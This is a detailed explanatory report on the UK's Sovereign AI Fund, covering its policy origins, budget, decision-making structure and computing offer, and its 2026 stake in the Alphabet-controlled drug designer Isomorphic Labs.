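# The UK Sovereign AI Fund's investment in Isomorphic Labs

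## How Britain came to set up a state investor in AI companies, January 2025 to March 2026

The Sovereign AI Fund, a venture fund owned by the British state, launched on 16 April 2026 with about £500 million for AI companies in Britain. Less than a month later it bought shares in Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design medicines. In a press release of 12 May 2026, *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, ministers said the fund backs "promising early-stage AI companies" and typically invests £1 million to £10 million. Isomorphic did not fit that description well. It is controlled by Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and the funding round that the British state joined raised $2.1 billion, as Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the same day. Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek also took part, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs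 Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). The Stack, a technology news site, highlighted the mismatch in the headline of its report, *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund*. The government did not disclose how much it invested, but even £10 million would have been less than one per cent of the round.

### How a venture fund works

A venture fund pays cash for newly issued shares in young private companies, which gives it a percentage of each business, called an equity stake. The companies don't have to repay the money. The fund profits only if someone later pays more for the shares, which mostly happens when a larger company buys the business or when the business lists on a stock exchange. Many young companies never reach either point, so a fund spreads its money across many companies and counts on a few big successes to cover the failures.

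Companies raise this money in rounds. The small early rounds are called pre-seed and seed, followed by Series A, Series B, Series C and so on, each usually larger than the last. One investor, the lead, negotiates the price and main terms and often invests the most. Co-investors then join on those terms. Thrive Capital, an American venture firm, led Isomorphic's Series B, and the Sovereign AI Fund was one of several co-investors. A co-investor putting in a small sum can accept or refuse the price but can seldom change it.

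Investors set the share price by agreeing on a valuation of the company. If they value a company at £80 million and put in £20 million of new money, the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, is £100 million, and they own 20 per cent between them. An investor who supplied £5 million owns 5 per cent. If the company later raises more money by issuing new shares that make up a fifth of the enlarged total, that investor has the same number of shares but owns only 4 per cent of the company, because 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4. This fall is called dilution. The stake can still rise in value. If the post-money valuation in the second round is £400 million, the 4 per cent is worth £16 million, more than three times what the investor paid. To keep 5 per cent, the investor has to buy more shares, which is called a follow-on investment, and funds commonly reserve money for this.

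Citizens can work out how much of a company the state owns only if they know both the amount invested and the post-money valuation, and either can be a commercial secret. A stake of a few per cent also gives the state a share of the gains but little say in how the company behaves. The company's directors and large shareholders decide whether to sell the business or move it abroad.

### The companies that Britain sold

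That limit matters because ministers wanted the fund to keep AI companies in Britain. The UK government's launch release of April 2026, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, said the fund would help them start and grow there "instead of seeing world-class ideas leave the UK". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised founders that they would "never have to choose between your ambition and your home". Alex DePledge, the Chancellor's adviser on entrepreneurship, thought that Britain had the talent but lacked the means to build large companies on it. Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* similarly described the purpose as turning British research into companies that produce growth. Kendall (2026) had also made a security argument that January, calling AI "the engine of economic power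 and of hard power" in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*.

The launch release named no company that Britain had lost, but DeepMind and Arm come up often in the wider British debate.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory about three years old, in January 2014. Google did not publish the price, which press reports put at around £400 million. DeepMind stayed in London and grew under American ownership. Its researchers built AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. In 2021 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, founded Isomorphic Labs to apply that line of work to medicines. In May 2026, twelve years after Google bought DeepMind, the British state bought a small stake in Isomorphic Labs.

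The sale of Arm, a Cambridge company whose processor designs are in most of the world's smartphones, was much bigger. The Japanese group SoftBank bought it for about £24 billion in 2016 and took it off the London stock market. SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to the American chipmaker Nvidia, abandoned that deal in 2022 after regulators objected, and floated Arm in New York in 2023. The flotation valued Arm at over £43 billion, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, published in June 2025, a gain on paper of about £19 billion in seven years. Arm still had around 3,000 staff in Britain and accounted for about a quarter of the British semiconductor industry's revenue in 2022.

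In both cases the laboratories and jobs largely stayed in Britain, but the profits and the final say on strategy went abroad with ownership. Official documents are somewhat inconsistent about whether this counts as a loss. The sector plan presents Arm as a British company and a national strength, and the government's main AI plan of January 2025 lists DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners". If these companies are winners, the complaint can only be about who receives the profits and controls strategy.

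A fund like this one would have done less about the sales of DeepMind and Arm than the rhetoric implies. If the state had owned 5 per cent of DeepMind when Google bought it in 2014, it would have received £20 million at the reported price. It would have received nothing from AlphaFold or anything else that followed, because the takeover would have ended its stake. It also could not have stopped the sale with 5 per cent, and shareholder agreements in private companies commonly oblige small holders to sell when the large ones do. Arm was a listed company worth many billions when SoftBank made its offer, far beyond the means of a fund with £500 million. Ministers can now block some takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, whether or not the state owns shares.

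A better case for the fund is that a company has less reason to accept an early foreign offer to buy it if it can raise money, hire researchers and get computing time in Britain. A few million pounds from the state is more likely to affect that decision for a start-up with ten employees than for a company that can raise hundreds of millions by itself.

### Recommendation 50

Within days of taking office in July 2024, Keir Starmer's government commissioned a report on AI from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. The government published it as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. Most of its fifty recommendations dealt with computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The last was to create a state unit, "UK Sovereign AI", with the power to invest and a mandate of "maximising the UK’s stake in frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems of the day.

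Clifford's reasoning differed from that of the 2026 launch speeches. He worried less about British companies leaving than about Britain having too few companies at the frontier. He thought that by 2029 AI could be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security, and that countries without frontier companies would have little influence over how the technology developed. He also thought the leading firms were so far ahead that private investors could not be expected to pay for a new challenger alone, especially over the next two or three years. He therefore wanted the state to step in, and he was open about how far this departed from usual British practice. His models were Japan's trade and industry ministry, MITI, and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, both famous for steering private industry towards goals chosen by officials.

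The unit was to decide which areas of AI research mattered most and make "concentrated bets in these areas". It could help founders start companies, join funding rounds, set up joint ventures, or partner with firms already at the frontier. Clifford singled out AI for science as a promising field because it had economic value and Britain had the researchers and useful public data. He used AlphaFold as his example of success. The investment in Isomorphic would be less surprising to a reader of the plan than to a reader of the fund's own press releases.

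Clifford put direct investment in companies first among the things the unit should offer. The others were sites and guaranteed access to computing power, responsible access to public data, help in bringing talented people to Britain, and links with the national security services. In return, Britain was to get a share of the economic gains and influence over the governance of frontier AI.

In their response of 13 January to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), UK ministers agreed to recommendation 50 but changed it. They promised a new "function" to support national champions and listed four ways it would work with companies. These were the last four items on Clifford's list. They left out the first, direct investment. The ministers' list opened with the word "including", so they had not ruled investment out, and elsewhere in the response they mentioned a chance to "secure a stake".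 But they did not commit any money or the power to buy shares. A statement on the UK Parliament website compared the planned team to the Vaccines Task Force, the small unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised companies computing power, data and talent. Further details were due in spring.

### Half a billion pounds, and a bank to invest it

In June 2025, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, set departmental budgets for the following years in its *Spending Review 2025* (2025). It gave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) over £2 billion to carry out Clifford's plan. This included "up to £500 million" for a UK Sovereign AI Unit, "working with the British Business Bank". The bank is a state-owned development bank that supports smaller companies, mostly by putting money into private funds and lenders.

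The Treasury had a reason to favour equity over grants, because the government's fiscal rules now took account of financial assets that the state held, such as shares. Buying shares therefore put less strain on ministers' borrowing targets than giving the same sum away, provided the shares kept their value. The Treasury wanted safeguards in return. Large and complex deals were to go through "expert public financial institutions" such as the British Business Bank. Investments had to offer either a financial return or a clear benefit to taxpayers, and the government undertook to report every year on its assets' performance.

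The new unit was small compared with the bank. The Treasury expected the bank to invest around £2.5 billion a year. If DSIT spread £500 million evenly over the four years of the settlement, the unit would have £125 million a year, a twentieth as much. The sector plan published later in June cited Isomorphic Labs' recent first round of outside funding, which raised £474 million, as a sign of the health of British AI. It did not present the company as short of capital. Two pages later, the plan announced £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. Isomorphic had raised nearly as much in a single round as the unit was to have for all its work over four years.

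According to techUK's *Industrial Strategy 2025*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, the government planned to judge the unit by the investment it brought in from others, the number of start-ups it supported, the outcomes of its partnerships and Britain's place in AI research rankings. It helps that these can be counted, but they would not show whether a company had stayed in Britain because of the unit. The investment figure could also mislead badly, because a fund that adds a small sum to a large round can record the rest as private money alongside its own, even if every other investor would have invested anyway.

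*Sovereign AI Unit* (Narayan, 2025), a written parliamentary answer of 16 September from a junior minister at DSIT, gives the clearest account of how the unit was meant to invest. The minister promised targeted support to turn start-ups into national champions, "with investment via the British Business Bank". DSIT would add what a bank could not, such as government contracts, help with regulation, and access to data and computing power. The main funding would not arrive until April 2026, but the unit had already put £8 million into OpenBind, a drug discovery consortium, and given research projects time on the AI Research Resource, the public network of supercomputers. The unit's first announced spending, eight months before it invested in Isomorphic, was therefore also on drug discovery, though the money went to a research consortium rather than a company.

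### A venture capitalist in the chair

On 20 November 2025 the government named James Wise as the unit's chair. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* later reported that Wise remained a partner at Balderton Capital, a London venture firm. His appointment was part of a package in the UK government's *AI to power national renewal* that also included up to £100 million to buy AI hardware from British start-ups and up to £250 million for computing power.

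Wise described the job in terms that ministers had not used before. The unit would launch in 2026 as "a new type of government fund", and would aim to be the first choice of founders building essential parts of Britain's AI economy and "to make a meaningful return for the British taxpayer". Venture capitalists also want to be founders' first choice, because good founders can often pick their investors, and a fund they do not want ends up with the companies that others have turned down. *James Wise*, a later interview on the podcast Anglofuturism, summed up his task as making the state behave "a little less like a grant machine".

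The two aims, earning returns and keeping companies in Britain, can conflict. If an American company offered a high price for a British one, selling would serve the first aim, since the public would share in the proceeds, but work against the second. Wise's statement included both aims but did not rank them.

That month, techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package* described a unit that would still work with the British Business Bank, as well as with Innovate UK, the government's agency for business innovation grants.

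### What "sovereign" was to mean

By then the government had described a unit and half a billion pounds of funding as "sovereign" without defining the word. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinises DSIT, raised this when Kendall appeared before it in December 2025. Its members wanted a definition of sovereign AI capability, an assessment of how much Britain had, and a way to measure and track it.

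Kendall (2025) replied on 18 December, in the last of the eight parts of a letter to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah. She defined sovereign capability as Britain having "what it needs" to lead the world in AI, and named two needs: domestic infrastructure for developing and running AI systems, and support for promising British companies to grow and compete with established firms. The rest of that part lists programmes and their budgets, covering the Sovereign AI Unit, £8 million for OpenBind, £5 million for a fellowship scheme and the spending that the government had announced in November. On the letter's first page, Kendall listed the committee's request as one for a definition, an assessment and a measure, but her answer contains no assessment of Britain's position and no measure. Its heading refers instead to how Britain would "determine and secure" its capabilities.

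She proposed specific measures for other areas. In the first part of the letter, she proposed to measure life sciences companies' access to capital by counting, among other things, how many were in the FTSE 350 share index and how many were valued above £10 billion. In the second part, on research spending in general, she listed patents, citations, private investment and jobs. Any of these could have been a starting point for AI, but they would not have measured sovereignty, which the committee had asked about, because each can rise while Britain grows more dependent on foreign suppliers.

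The definition sets a goal, global leadership, but does not specify what a country must own or control to be sovereign. A stricter definition might require Britain to be able to keep running essential AI systems if a foreign government or company withdrew its help. Another might depend on who owns the companies or who can give them orders. Under Kendall's wording, a foreign-controlled firm could qualify as long as it did important work in Britain, and she gave no test for what makes a company British. This vagueness was useful to a fund that did not yet know what it would be able to buy, but it also meant that nobody outside the government could show that a purchase fell outside the fund's purpose.

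### From the bank to direct investment

The description of the unit in Kendall's letter closely follows Narayan's September answer, with the same levers in the same order (procurement, regulation, data, talent and computing power), but she wrote only of "investment" where Narayan had written of investment "via the British Business Bank". An omission in a letter proves little, but the January 2026 progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* did not restore the reference to the bank when it described the unit as using up to £500 million to "invest in and support" AI companies.

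The new design was official by 19 March, when Narayan (2026) was asked what assessment the government had made of DSIT itself taking equity stakes in AI companies. He answered that Sovereign AI was "a new government VC fund" and that "direct equity investment" would be central to it. The purpose was now to keep companies' headquarters, staff and growth in Britain, and to give the country a stake in important technologies. He did not compare this approach with the route through the bank or explain why the government had left that route.

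The same month, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and Kendall presented a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum computing, which Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader* described as a record. Quantum technology received £2 billion, and the remaining £500 million was for the Sovereign AI Fund, which was due to launch in April at the offices of Wayve, a London maker of self-driving software. The Treasury had set aside the same sum nine months before, and this looks like the same money. The name was new, as what had been a unit with an investment offer was now called a fund.

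Direct investment means that the state's own team chooses the companies and negotiates with them, and that a government-owned company, British Technology Investments, buys the shares. One likely motive for the change is speed, since start-up funding rounds can close in weeks, and ministers emphasised at the launch that the fund would move as fast as a private one. Another may be to combine equity with what Narayan called "government-only support levers", because a founder who wants money, visas and supercomputer time would rather deal with one office than with a department and a bank. The disadvantage is that investment decisions are closer to ministers than they would be at a development bank, which has its own board. Such a bank also has long practice in valuing companies, expertise that the Treasury had praised the previous June and that a science department had to build from scratch.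 However, the Treasury's preference for such bodies applied to large and complex deals, and purchases of £1 million to £10 million are arguably neither.

The government had now adopted direct investment, which Clifford had put at the top of his list but ministers had at first left out. Its strategy still differed from his. He had wanted a few concentrated bets that might produce a company at the frontier, whereas spreading £500 million across small investments is closer to what an ordinary early-stage fund does. He had also wanted Britain to have influence over how frontier AI is governed, but ministers had dropped this aim from their descriptions and talked instead about returns and anchoring companies in Britain. The aim would have been hard to keep, because a small stake in a start-up gives the state little hold over the American companies that build the most capable models.

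The state-owned British Business Bank continued to invest in its own right. When the fund invested in the start-up Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026, officials added a note to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026) to explain that the fund's money came on top of the bank's.

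## What the Sovereign AI Fund offers and who takes its decisions

Ministers launched the Sovereign AI Fund at Wayve's London headquarters on 16 April 2026, announcing one purchase of shares and six awards of supercomputer time. James Wise, the fund's chair, used the event to respond to some venture capitalists' predictions that a state fund would be slow and bureaucratic. According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, he described a recent deal in which the team met the founders on a Monday, did its checks on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and took the founders out to celebrate on Thursday.

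Private funds sometimes move that fast on a small deal they badly want, because only a few partners have to agree. A fund that spends public money has to account to Parliament for it, which usually involves more people and paperwork. The government tried to avoid this by letting a small committee approve most investments and keeping ministers out of individual decisions.

### The mandate

The fund's slogan is that founders should "start here, scale here, and win everywhere". Sovereign AI's essay *From investment to sovereignty* (May 2026) argued that Britain does not need to be self-sufficient in every part of AI, and that trying to be would cut it off from good work done elsewhere. The team wanted to invest in fields where British companies could become indispensable to the rest of the world, which it called building a "sovereign edge" instead of a "sovereign wall".

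This is more specific than the definition of sovereignty that Liz Kendall gave MPs in December. The idea seems to be that other countries will hesitate to cut Britain off if they need something it makes. For that to work, Britain has to keep some control over the companies that make it. Arm, which the essay lists among the country's successes, is about as indispensable as a technology company can be, but its Japanese owner could still list it in New York.

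The essay named five priority areas: medical research using AI, efficient computing, AI for science, new kinds of AI model, and AI governance and safety. Isomorphic Labs' drug design falls under the first and arguably the third. The October 2026 Budget added a sixth area, physical and industrial AI, which covers robots and factories. These areas cover a large part of what AI start-ups do, so the investment team must mostly use its own judgement to choose between companies.

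The test of whether a company is British enough is also loose, because any one of four ties to Britain satisfies it. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), published in August, described the portfolio companies as "firmly anchored" because each had its founders, its leadership, its operating headquarters or a large share of its staff in Britain. Odyssey, one of the six companies that received computing time at the launch, has operations in California as well as a British team.

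The law firm Travers Smith pointed out in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* that the fund relies on incentives and does not require the companies it backs to stay in the UK. The fund will pay the legal fees of a foreign start-up that wants to become a British company. Travers Smith thought relying on incentives was probably the right approach, since compulsion rarely produces the best companies, but noted that the incentives then have to be better than what founders can get elsewhere.

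### Investments of £1 million to £10 million

Sovereign AI advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million on its home page, at any stage from "Pre-Seed to Growth", but Tech.eu reported at the launch that the fund was generally investing £5 million to £10 million, usually in seed and Series A rounds. Tech.eu also reported that the fund would lead some rounds and follow another investor in others.

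The website's metadata, which search engines read but visitors don't normally see, gives a different range, £1 million to £20 million. The limit does not seem to have changed, however, as the visible page still gave £10 million as the maximum in early December 2026, after the Budget had increased the fund's money. The maximum is not absolute. When the UK government announced the fund's second investment in April, officials described £1 million to £10 million as typical and added that "every company's circumstances will be different". They also said that the fund, like most venture funds, would not disclose individual amounts, so outsiders can't check how often it goes above £10 million.

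The stake that £10 million buys depends on the company's stage. It buys 20 per cent of a company with a post-money valuation of £50 million, enough to make the state one of the largest shareholders, but 1 per cent of a company valued at £1 billion. The fund can take part in growth rounds, as it promises on its home page, but its usual sums are too small to give it much influence in them.

Travers Smith saw this as the main weakness of the design. It argued that Britain has had enough money for start-ups but too little from British investors later, when companies need far larger sums. It compared the fund with the European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund, which is to have €5 billion and invest €100 million or more at a time. Wise argued at the launch that a small investment at the right moment can change a company's course, and said the fund would introduce its founders to bigger investors,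 including the British Business Bank, when they needed them. These introductions may well help, but the fund would still depend on other investors at the stage when British companies have tended to look abroad for money.

The fund invests on market terms alongside private investors, which normally means paying the same price per share and getting the same rights. Investing this way has a legal advantage, because British law does not treat public money as a subsidy if the company could have got the same terms on the market. It also gives taxpayers some protection, since private investors are risking their own money at the same price. But it limits what the state can ask for. If the fund insisted on a veto over moving the headquarters abroad, for example, a founder with other offers could turn it down.

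The fund's first share purchase was in Callosum, a London company founded by two Cambridge PhDs. Callosum makes software that lets different types of computer chip work together on the same AI task, so customers depend less on any one chipmaker. The fund's investment in Ineffable Intelligence followed on 27 April. David Silver founded the company after leading research at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system learns by trial and error. He worked there on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Ineffable aims to build systems that discover things for themselves instead of learning mainly from human writing. The British Business Bank also invested in Ineffable. The government did not disclose any of the amounts.

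It is not obvious that either company lacked other options. Silver is among the best-known AI researchers in the world, and Wise had said that every company the fund backed "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success". A fund with this standard will often pick the same companies as private investors, which is good for returns but makes it harder to show that the state's money made a difference.

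### Supercomputer time

The rest of the offer differs more clearly from what a private fund can do. The largest part of it is computing power. A start-up can receive up to 1 million free GPU hours on the public supercomputers of the AI Research Resource (AIRR). One GPU hour is an hour's use of one AI processor, so with 1 million hours a company could run 1,000 processors day and night for about six weeks.

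Isambard-AI in Bristol is one of the machines that provide the awarded computing time, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. It has 5,448 Nvidia processors, and a company with the maximum award would use up its hours in under eight days if it used the whole machine. This is a lot of computing for a start-up with a few dozen staff, but little compared with what the largest AI companies use to train their best models.

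The award's monetary value is less clear. The UK government gave no price per hour at the launch and said only that the fund would provide computing time worth "tens of millions of pounds" over the year. Rental prices vary with the type of processor and the length of the contract. A full award saves a start-up £2 million if it would otherwise have paid £2 an hour, or £4 million at £4 an hour. The award would match a £10 million investment only at £10 an hour, which is well above what long-term customers typically paid for processors like Isambard-AI's in 2025. The maximum award is therefore probably worth much less than the maximum investment.

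A founder might still prefer the public award because it does not require giving up any shares. Raising £2 million for computing from investors at a post-money valuation of £20 million would mean selling 10 per cent of the company.

The fund selected the first six recipients through an open competition. It judged them on their relevance to British capabilities, growth prospects, research quality and need for the computing.

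| Company | What it works on |
|---|---|
| Prima Mente | AI models of biological data, for research on brain diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| Cosine | Coding agents for defence and regulated industries, able to run entirely on a customer's own computers |
| Cursive | AI agents that go on learning as people use them |
| Doubleword | Software for running trained AI models more cheaply and under the user's control |
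| Twig Bio | An AI model for designing biological strains for use in manufacturing |
| Odyssey | "World models", which learn how the world behaves from images, sound and other data |

Demand soon far exceeded these awards. In June, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that the team had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, an average of roughly 330,000 each. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, running nonstop with no other users. The government doubled the computing time available to start-ups, and the fund later closed the round, although officials had promised at the launch to consider applications on a rolling basis.

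The figures suggest that start-ups do want computing from the state, though free goods always attract applicants and some would presumably have asked for less if they had to pay. University researchers use the same machines, so the awards leave them with fewer hours unless the network grows, a loss that does not appear in the fund's accounts.

### Rights of first refusal

Some of the six companies gave the fund a right of first refusal in return for the computing time. When one of them next raises money, it must offer the fund a stake before offering that stake to others. The government did not say how many companies had agreed, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya puts the number at five in its briefing *Sovereign AI Fund*.

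Officials said these rights would ensure that "the public captures value from the deployment of national resources", but the rights may do so only in part. Suppose a company uses £2 million of free computing to build a better model, and investors then value it at £100 million instead of £50 million. An ordinary right of first refusal lets the fund buy in, but at the new price, so £5 million buys 5 per cent of the company instead of 10 per cent. The existing shareholders receive the increase in value that the public computing helped to create. The state could have shared in that increase if it had asked for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. The government has not published the agreements, so they may contain something of this kind, but nothing in its description suggests that they do.

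A right of first refusal is still useful when investors want more shares than a company is selling, as is often the case with the best companies. It also lets the fund get to know a company at little expense before investing. The fund can see what the founders do with six weeks on a supercomputer, then decide whether to invest £5 million.

### Visas, datasets and contracts

Companies that receive investment also get visa decisions within one working day, and the fund pays for an initial ten visas for research staff. It promises direct contact with officials who can sort out delays.

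The arrangement uses existing types of visa. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists six eligible routes, including the Skilled Worker and Global Talent visas, and states that the fund reimburses companies for the costs. These include application fees, the surcharge that migrants pay towards the health service, the charge on employers who sponsor foreign workers, and fees for priority and super-priority processing, which ordinary applicants can also buy. At least part of the fast track may therefore be an existing paid service for which the state now covers the fee. The fund has since opened the scheme to some companies that receive its other support without selling it shares.

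Ten visas save a company thousands of pounds each, much less than a £5 million investment. Faster visa decisions could matter more than the savings, because a researcher with several job offers may not wait months for an answer from the Home Office.

The fund's "strategic assets" programme pays for things that many companies could use but none has a good reason to build alone. It started with datasets and automated laboratories, where robots run experiments planned by software. A start-up can apply by itself or with universities, and the result must be accessible to other firms that need it. Funding a shared dataset is a fairly traditional use of public money, and the case for it is stronger than the case for buying shares, because private investors seldom pay for something their competitors can also use.

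Finally, the fund helps companies find early public contracts, test their products independently and deal with regulators. In August 2026 it opened a £100 million scheme for buying new AI products from small firms. A contract brings in revenue without the founders giving up any shares, and gives other buyers evidence that the product works. Travers Smith thought it could also reassure investors. But the state is in an awkward position if it has to choose between a supplier it partly owns and that supplier's rivals.

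The fund has published few conditions for its support. Companies go through checks and must obey the law. The fund's website specifically mentions copyright law, which has been a source of tension between AI companies and British authors and musicians.

### How much of the £500 million is for shares

The £500 million has to cover much of this as well as shares. *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament on 8 June by the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, describes a fund "backed by around £500 million" that combines equity investment with public computing, research funding, procurement and help with recruitment. At the launch, officials had also mentioned a £282 million offer for research and development by AI start-ups, which included the money for datasets.

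The government has not published how the £500 million is divided. If the whole £282 million comes out of it, £218 million is left for buying shares and everything else. But officials did not say that it does, and some of the research money could come from other budgets.

The best available evidence on the equity part is DSIT's (2026) memorandum to Parliament of 27 May on its spending plans for 2026–27. It sets aside £49.8 million for Sovereign AI under "financial transactions", the Treasury's category for spending that leaves the state with a financial asset, such as a loan or a shareholding. The previous year's figure was zero. The money is ring-fenced, so DSIT needs the Treasury's permission to use any left over to fill gaps elsewhere. DSIT stated in an earlier memorandum that financial transactions do not count as research and development, so the £282 million offer is unlikely to include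 money for shares.

A budget of £49.8 million would pay for about ten investments of £5 million in a year, or five of almost £10 million. The memorandum has a separate line of £60 million, up from £20 million the year before, for British Technology Investments (BTI), which buys shares for the fund. DSIT did not explain how much of this, if any, was for the fund, so under these two lines the fund could have had between £49.8 million and £109.8 million for shares that year.

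DSIT's capital budgets run for four years, to 2029–30. If the fund received £49.8 million each year, the total would be £199 million, not far from the £218 million left after the research offer. This could easily be a coincidence, since funds seldom spend the same amount every year. But if the estimate is about right, only around two-fifths of the headline sum was for shares, which would make the fund a much smaller investor than its name and publicity suggest. The £199 million would pay for 40 investments of £5 million, with nothing kept back for follow-on investments.

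### Who approves an investment

Press reports sometimes confuse the roles of the three people who have led the fund. Wise is the chair. Joséphine Kant, formerly of the American start-up investor Y Combinator, led the ventures team at the launch as Head of Ventures, and by November her title was Investment Partner. Suzanne Ashman became managing partner in May 2026, after the first two investments. Sovereign AI (2026) said on its website that she would lead the £500 million fund, and described her as a former general partner at the London venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude. Her appointment and outside interests later became part of the dispute over the fund.

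The managing partner has the most direct power over what the fund buys. Under the job description in Sovereign AI's *Managing Partner*, the holder is responsible for the investment strategy and for finding, assessing and completing deals. Investment partners do much of the work on each deal. According to the advertisement for Sovereign AI's *Investment Partner*, they take a deal from the first meeting to completion and assess its commercial potential and strategic importance. The post paid £174,000 a year on a 24-month contract. The listed benefits did not include a share of the fund's profits, which is how successful private venture investors make most of their money. Start-ups often take a decade to succeed or fail, so unless the government renews these contracts, the investment partners will leave long before the results of their investments are known.

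When the team wants to invest, the proposal goes to the fund's Investment Committee. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer of 22 May, Narayan (2026) explained that BTI's board had delegated authority to the committee, which would take "the vast majority" of decisions, and that the board itself might decide exceptional cases. A second answer with the same title and date (Narayan, 2026) adds that the managing partner chairs the committee and that the committee has authority only "to a set limit". The committee reports every month to BTI's board, which reviews the fund's performance, and to a Sovereign AI Strategy Board, which oversees the whole programme, including its non-equity support.

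Narayan called the committee independent. Ministers have no part in its decisions, but it is hardly independent of the investment team, because the person who oversees the deals also chairs the meeting that approves them. Partners in private venture funds usually vote on the deals they find too, but they typically have their own money at stake and have to persuade investors to back their next fund. In the Sovereign AI Fund, the check has to come from BTI's board and the Strategy Board, which mostly see decisions after the committee has made them. The managing partner has to step aside where a personal or financial interest might conflict with a decision, under arrangements agreed with DSIT's permanent secretary.

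BTI is older than the fund. Its Companies House register entry, *BRITISH TECHNOLOGY INVESTMENTS LIMITED*, shows that it was set up in September 2019 as a company limited by guarantee, which means that it has no shareholders. Its listed business is venture capital. At least one of its directors in early 2025 was a civil servant. In July 2026 DSIT (2026) published a statement of who answers to Parliament for its money, and gave BTI as an example of a small public body with minimal funding, although DSIT had given the company a budget line of £60 million two months earlier. The description may have been out of date, but it suggests that the department had not fully adjusted to BTI's changing role.

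Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for it. Before DSIT's work passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade later in the year, DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official, was also personally accountable for whether the money was properly spent and gave good value. Ministers don't choose the investments, so a founder or a large company can't get public money just by lobbying them. Ministers also have to defend investments in the House of Commons that they did not make, and can refer critics to a committee whose reasoning is confidential.

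In his answers, Narayan did not give the committee's spending limit, explain what counts as an exceptional case or name the other members. The day after the government announced its investment in Isomorphic, an MP asked what part the fund's chair would play in approving investments, but Narayan did not mention the chair in his reply. He also did not say who chaired the committee in April, when the fund invested in Callosum and Ineffable Intelligence but had not yet appointed its managing partner.

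### How the government will judge the fund

In the first of his May answers, Narayan also said the government would judge the fund by how well it grew strategically important AI companies and anchored them in Britain, how much private capital it mobilised, and whether it strengthened the wider British AI industry. The usual controls on public money would also apply. He gave no targets or dates.

Narayan's aims for the fund do not include financial return, although Wise had promised a meaningful return when he took the job, and the fund chooses companies partly for their commercial promise. Ministers may have left it out because venture funds usually show losses in their early years, when the weak companies fail and the strong ones have not yet been sold. The fund could therefore lose money and still meet every aim Narayan named.

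Anchoring is the aim closest to the fund's purpose, but it is hard to measure using the definition that officials used in August. Under that definition, a company with its founders in London counts as anchored on the day the fund invests, and would still count years later if it had moved its headquarters and most of its staff to California but the founders had stayed. A better test would track where each company adds jobs, pays tax and makes its decisions, and compare it with similar companies that the fund turned down. The fund could find companies for this comparison among the more than 200 that applied for computing time in the first months.

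In May, an MP asked what assessment the government had made of the fund's effect on Britain's reliance on foreign AI infrastructure. Narayan replied by describing the fund and saying it had made three equity investments and six computing awards. He said the aim was greater "resilience, choice and influence", but didn't explain how to measure them. It was perhaps too early for an assessment, as the fund had launched only seven weeks earlier.

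DSIT's budget memorandum lists as measures the number of new British "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) and the value of equity investment in research-intensive British businesses. Both could rise even if the fund made no difference, as could the investment total that the government had planned to track in 2025.

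## Isomorphic Labs before the government invested

The fund counts a company as British if it has any one of four ties to the country. Isomorphic Labs easily qualifies, since its founder comes from London and its headquarters are there. When Sovereign AI announced the investment, Joséphine Kant, the fund's Head of Ventures, stressed that "it's being built in Britain". But ownership isn't one of the four ties, and Isomorphic's British filings list an American company as its controller.

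### A spin-out with a shared chief executive

Demis Hassabis developed the idea for the company with Colin Murdoch, who became its president. *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn* (Pratty, 2026) gives Murdoch's reasons for setting it up outside DeepMind. DeepMind employed mostly machine learning researchers, engineers and product managers, and had no career ladder for the chemists, biologists and pharmacologists that a drug company needs. A separate company could also have a clearer mission and its own culture.

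Despite the separation, Hassabis was chief executive of both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind in May 2026. This has helped Isomorphic, which developed AlphaFold 3 jointly with DeepMind, but it also means that the founder whose presence helps to make the company British had a second, very demanding job at Google. Much of the management presumably falls to the president, Max Jaderberg. He had built up the company's AI work from the start and took over from Murdoch on 1 January 2026, as Isomorphic Labs (2025) had announced in November.

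The company announced an office in Lausanne, Switzerland, in December 2022 and later opened it. It opened another in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 2025. Both offices are near many pharmaceutical companies and researchers, so the company could expand substantially without adding many jobs in London.

### What the company filings show

British companies have to tell Companies House, the public register, who controls them. A controller is broadly anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or who can appoint most of the directors. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a commercial profile using the register's data from late 2025, names Alphabet as the only controller and shows a single shareholder, which appears to be an American holding company. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reported that the London company's immediate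 parent, a US entity belonging to Alphabet, had put £182 million into it that August.

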